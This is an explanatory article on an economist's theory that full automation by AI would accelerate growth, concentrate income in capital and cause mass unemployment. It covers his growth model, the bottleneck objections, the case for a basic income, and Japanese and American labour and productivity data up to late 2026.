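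There are strong incentives to let AI make decisions without people. At the 2016 event, Takahashi said that AI becomes more valuable as it handles more situations by itself, and less valuable if it has to wait for instructions. In Inoue's theory of a second great divergence, countries that hold back on automation fall behind those that don't. A government that believed him would have a reason to automate decisions that it would prefer, for safety, to leave to people.

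On the other side, the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa (2026), in *AIは「労働者親和型」に*, distinguishes what is technically possible from what society allows, citing weapons of mass destruction and genetic engineering as examples. He regards how much people use AI as a choice for society. This supports Inoue's hope only if governments make and enforce that choice. Even then, a small number of people could make the important decisions. The argument would show that AI cannot safely take every job, but AI could still take most of them.

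People could also keep the decisions in name only. Nishigaki warns that human and machine judgement may become so entangled that nobody can tell who decided what, and that people will be tempted to blame the AI for their mistakes. Inoue expects people to do "direction" work, telling AI what to make. At the April 2026 meeting, a panel member named Oyama said that someone who has never made anything cannot direct well and may only seem to be in charge while the AI sets the direction. Inoue agreed that good direction requires skill and knowledge, and recommended education and hands-on experience. But he also expects the labour market to stop paying for skill and knowledge as such. If it does, fewer people will have a reason to spend years acquiring them, and those who keep the final decision may not know enough to overrule the machine.

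## Growth, unemployment and basic income

Inoue bases his economic forecasts on a standard growth model, changed only so that production no longer requires human labour. He first made this change in a 2015 paper, and his 2026 slides still use the same kind of equation.

### Growth with human workers

Inoue's 2016 conference paper begins with farming societies, which produced food from land and labour. When farming methods improved, people had more children but could not make more land, so income per person fell back to subsistence. Industrial societies escaped this trap because factories can make more machines, so part of each year's output becomes the next year's equipment.

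But machines still needed workers. Economists often describe such an economy with the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = AK<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>. Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (mainly machines), L is labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Inoue's 2018 slides, two machines and five workers make three cars, so four machines and ten workers make six. Doubling only the number of machines raises output by much less, about 26% when α is one third.

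These diminishing returns eventually stop growth that comes from saving alone. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, but wear and tear rises in step with the number of machines, until people's savings are only enough to replace what wears out and equip any new workers. After that, output per person grows at roughly the rate of technical progress. Inoue told the land ministry in 2018 that his calculations gave about 2% a year at most, close to American growth over the previous 20 years. He attributed the faster growth of China and India to catching up.

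### Growth without workers

If AI and robots can do all the work, labour (L) drops out of the equation, which becomes Y = AK. Doubling the machines then doubles output, because a shortage of workers no longer limits production. The French economist Thomas Piketty called this a "pure robot-economy", and Inoue calls it a pure mechanised economy.

The growth rate follows in three steps:

1. People save a share *s* of output and invest it, while a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year. Capital therefore changes by sY − δK.
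2. Dividing by K, and using Y = AK, gives capital's growth rate, sA − δ.
3. Output grows at the rate of capital plus the rate of technology, *g*. Its growth rate is therefore **sA − δ + g**.

Since A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too, even if technology improves at a constant rate. Suppose people save a fifth of output (s = 0.2), 100 yen of machines produces 35 yen of output a year (A = 0.35), 5% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 2% a year.

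| Years after full automation | Growth rate | Output, compared with the start | Output if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.4% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 9.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 |

This is a huge change over a generation, but a gradual one. Popular accounts made it sound much faster. Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, illustrated Inoue's theory with growth of 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. With these numbers, growth rises far more slowly. It would take about 78 years to reach 30% a year, a rate that Inoue's 2026 slides report as a possibility raised by Aschenbrenner.

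Explosive growth would come far sooner if AI also sped up research. With g at 10% instead of 2%, growth would start at 12% and reach 30% in about 13 years. Inoue's 2025 paper on general AI and the economy relies on this faster research. The explosive growth he forecasts therefore requires AI that can both do science and replace workers.

The starting value of A also matters a great deal, but nobody has observed a fully automated economy in which to measure it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. In the example above, even an economy that invested all its output would start at only 32% growth. Binder must therefore expect machines to produce far more, relative to their cost, than the 35 yen per 100 assumed here.

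### The second great divergence

In the 19th century, Western economies took off while most of Asia and Africa stagnated, which historians call the "great divergence". Inoue expects a second one between countries that automate early and those that do not. In the worked example, two countries that start level differ by a factor of four after 30 years. The 2026 slides add that the growing countries will control the stagnating ones.

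Inoue thinks the leading power in each industrial revolution was the country that first spread its key technology: Britain with steam, then the United States with the combustion engine and later the computer. According to the land ministry's summary of his 2018 talk, he had expected the United States to lead again but had come to think it would be China. He feared that Japan, the first Asian country to industrialise, might this time stay behind while China and India took off. He thought a country that avoided AI and robots for fear of unemployment would be choosing stagnation.

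Inoue's 2025 article is in some tension with this theory. He says there that people all over the world could use general AI as soon as it exists, because software is cheap. If so, a lasting gap between countries would have to come from things that are harder to copy than the AI itself, such as robots, power stations and data centres, or from profits going to foreign owners. He does expect the cost of robots to slow their spread in poorer countries.

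### The tasks that stay hard to automate

Economists' main objection is to the step from "AI does most work" to "AI does all of it". *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats production as many tasks that AI gradually takes over. When the tasks depend on one another, growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine of them. The same workers can then make at most ten times as much, however good the AI becomes. The remaining human hour also becomes the scarce part, so workers could keep a substantial share of income.

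This is a problem for Inoue, who thinks that some creative, managerial and caring work will stay human. He could partly answer it by pointing out that human designers would not necessarily hold back manufacturing, since machines can make a million copies of a product that a person designs once. Nursing is different, because each patient needs the nurse's time.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, accepts that bottlenecks slow growth but thinks people can work around many of them. If energy is scarce, for example, engineers can find methods that use less of it. He expects that once AI has made thinking cheap, automating the remaining physical work will be so profitable that it will attract investment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews some models in which machines produce more machines and others in which AI also improves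 technology, which speeds up growth further. *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变*, a 2026 policy note from ShanghaiTech University, contrasts this kind of self-improvement with Charles Jones's recent "weak links" model, in which physical bottlenecks hold growth back.

Korinek's answer is a good reason to doubt that any particular bottleneck is permanent. It is less useful for predicting when a bottleneck will end, because building robots, factories and power stations takes years even when funding is available.

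Ikeuchi (2026), in *Economics in the Age of AI*, points out that even a fully automated society would face bottlenecks unrelated to labour, because land, good locations, energy and rare metals would still be limited. Inoue's own history supports this worry. In his account, farming societies stayed poor because land was an input that nobody could make. Y = AK omits such inputs, but machines also need space, energy and metals, and if these run short, adding machines will bring diminishing returns again.

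### From growth to unemployment

Under full automation, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. As machines get cheaper, that limit falls, and wages become a tiny part of a growing economy. In his 2017 journal article, Inoue concludes that labour's share of income approaches 0% and capital's approaches 100%, which would leave anyone who owns no capital with almost no income.

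His most dramatic forecast came in an October 2015 magazine article, whose title said that only a tenth of the population would be able to work in 30 years. A tenth of Japan's current population is about 12 million people, compared with 69 million workers now. In the 2026 slides, he keeps the idea but is vaguer about the number. He predicts that by 2050 a very small part of the population will do creative, managerial or caring work, and most people will build their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children or play.

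Many economists reply that earlier machines caused only local and temporary unemployment. Inoue agrees about the past, when farm workers moved into factories and factory workers into services because people can learn many different jobs. But he argues that general AI can also learn many jobs, so it may already be doing the new jobs by the time displaced workers look for them.

In Inoue's view, whether a gain in productivity destroys jobs depends on how much demand grows. If AI halves the labour needed for a product and its price falls, customers may buy more. Employment stays the same if sales double, but falls by a quarter if they rise by only half. Inoue expects demand to respond strongly for luxuries and weakly for necessities. He therefore thinks it matters little whether a technology replaces workers or assists them. A program that helps people make slides also reduces the number of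 people a company needs for that work, unless the company wants many more slides.

The 2025 article predicts that office workers will suffer first. Software costs little to install, although companies will need years to reorganise around it. Robots need dexterous hands, maintenance and a large initial payment. In the meantime, Inoue wants better pay and status for manual work, and he would welcome many people leaving office work. The 2025 paper predicts that general-purpose robots will replace manual jobs as well, which could cause mass unemployment.

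### Weak demand and a basic income

In the growth model, everything people save turns into new machines, so there can be no slump. Inoue argues separately that a slump could occur if machines keep producing more while people without wages buy less. Ikeuchi describes a 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas with a similar mechanism, in which each company gains by cutting staff but all of them lose customers.

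Even then, a slump is not certain, because the owners of capital could keep total demand high by spending their profits or investing them in more machines. But people without capital would still be poor, so the case for redistribution is stronger than the forecast of a slump.

Inoue's remedy is a basic income. In 2018 he suggested paying everyone 70,000 yen a month, which would cost about 100 trillion yen a year. Savings on child allowances, unemployment insurance and other programmes would cover part of this. He gave a 25-percentage-point rise in income tax as an example of how to fund the remaining 64 trillion yen.

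Inoue replied to the objection that Japan has too much public debt to afford a basic income. He said the total cost is misleading because most people would both pay into the scheme and receive money from it. If the tax rate on all income rose by 25 percentage points, someone earning 2 million yen a year would pay an extra 500,000 and receive 840,000, while someone earning 6 million would pay an extra 1.5 million and receive the same 840,000. The extra tax would equal the payment at an income of 3.36 million yen, before counting any benefits that the scheme replaces. The state could pay or collect only the difference, an arrangement called a negative income tax, and it could also raise inheritance tax.

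This means less money passes through the treasury, but richer people still lose just as much. Inoue recognised this and said the real question was whether they could bear the burden and would agree to it. He also thought the deficit was not a major worry, because the Bank of Japan was buying government debt and the economy needed more money.

That last argument was more convincing in 2018 than it is now. In September 2026, average pay was 4.4% higher than a year earlier and real pay was 2.0% higher, according to 日本時事新聞's *実質賃金、9月は確報で2.0％増* (2026). This implies that prices were rising by about 2.4%. Creating money to fund a basic income in those conditions would risk more inflation. It would be safer in the future Inoue describes, where machines produce more than people can afford to buy.

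Inoue expects AI to make a larger basic income possible. If output grew as in the worked example, the same share of it would pay the same number of people about 500,000 yen each per month after 30 years. But by then wages would be a poor source of tax, so most of the money would have to come from the owners of capital.

More jobs would not necessarily remove the need for a basic income. In *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, Inoue (2021) notes that new creative occupations, such as making online videos, pay a few people very well, while the largest group earns 100,000 yen a year or less. He had expected the public to see this need only around 2030, but thought the poverty caused by COVID-19 had brought that forward by ten years.

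### The evidence by late 2026

Inoue's prediction about productivity is still open. In 2018 he said AI would show up in Japan's economic statistics around 2030, or in 2025 at the earliest. Morikawa's *人工知能の生産性効果* (2025) uses a survey from the end of 2024 to estimate that AI had raised productivity across the Japanese economy by 0.5% compared with a world without it. Only 11.7% of workers used AI in their jobs. An effect that small, built up over several years and estimated from workers' own answers, is not yet the visible change Inoue predicted.

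AI use has probably grown since, though survey figures differ widely. *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む* (野石, 2026), a summary of the government's latest labour white paper, reports that 9.2% of Japanese companies used AI, according to 2023 data, compared with an average of 20.2% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 86.4% of companies used generative AI for at least one kind of work, a measure that can include companies that use it very little.

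American productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to its long-run average, and AI's contribution is unknown. Inoue said the United States or China would take off first. Both lead in developing AI, but growth in neither country has yet accelerated year after year as it does in his model.

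His labour market forecast has been more accurate. He said in 2018 that until about 2030 Japan would have too few people for physical work and too many for office work. The October 2026 figures for vacancies and job seekers at public employment offices, reported in 日本時事新聞's *有効求人倍率、2026年10月は1.19倍で前月と同水準* (2026), closely fit this forecast.

| Occupation | Openings per job seeker |
|---|---|
| Structural construction work | 8.55 |
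| Care work | 3.96 |
| Driving | 2.56 |
| General office work | 0.30 |
| Art, design, photography and filming | 0.15 |

For general office work, 406,213 people were competing for 122,582 openings. But the mismatch already existed when Inoue made the forecast, so he was predicting that it would last. He also blames it partly on older information technology and, in the 2025 article, on the growing number of graduates. Akinai (2026), in *人手不足の全体像*, reports that the white paper found no evidence that AI had caused large job losses. The white paper does cite an official projection of about 4.4 million surplus office workers by 2040.

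The figure for artists and designers counts against Inoue's hope that creative work will remain, though many people have always wanted these jobs. The shortage of drivers fits his expectation that fully driverless trucks would not be available until around 2030. In 2021 he thought the technology for nearly full automation of logistics would be ready in 2030 but would take another 15 years to spread.

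Japan shows no sign yet of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 2.4% in October, and Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026) reports that 410,000 of the unemployed had been dismissed and 710,000 had quit. Employment reached 69 million, the most since comparable records began in 1953, according to 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026). The white paper attributes the rise in employment in 2025 mainly to women and older people.

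National totals can mask problems in particular groups. In his 2026 slides, Inoue mentions a hiring freeze for young Americans and a fall in the hiring of middle-aged programmers in Japan. He links both to AI agents that write code.

Inoue's main forecast depends on AI that can replace workers across the economy, so low unemployment today does not refute it. Low unemployment also does not guarantee a long warning before such a change. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise at first because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse once machines can do about 80% of tasks.
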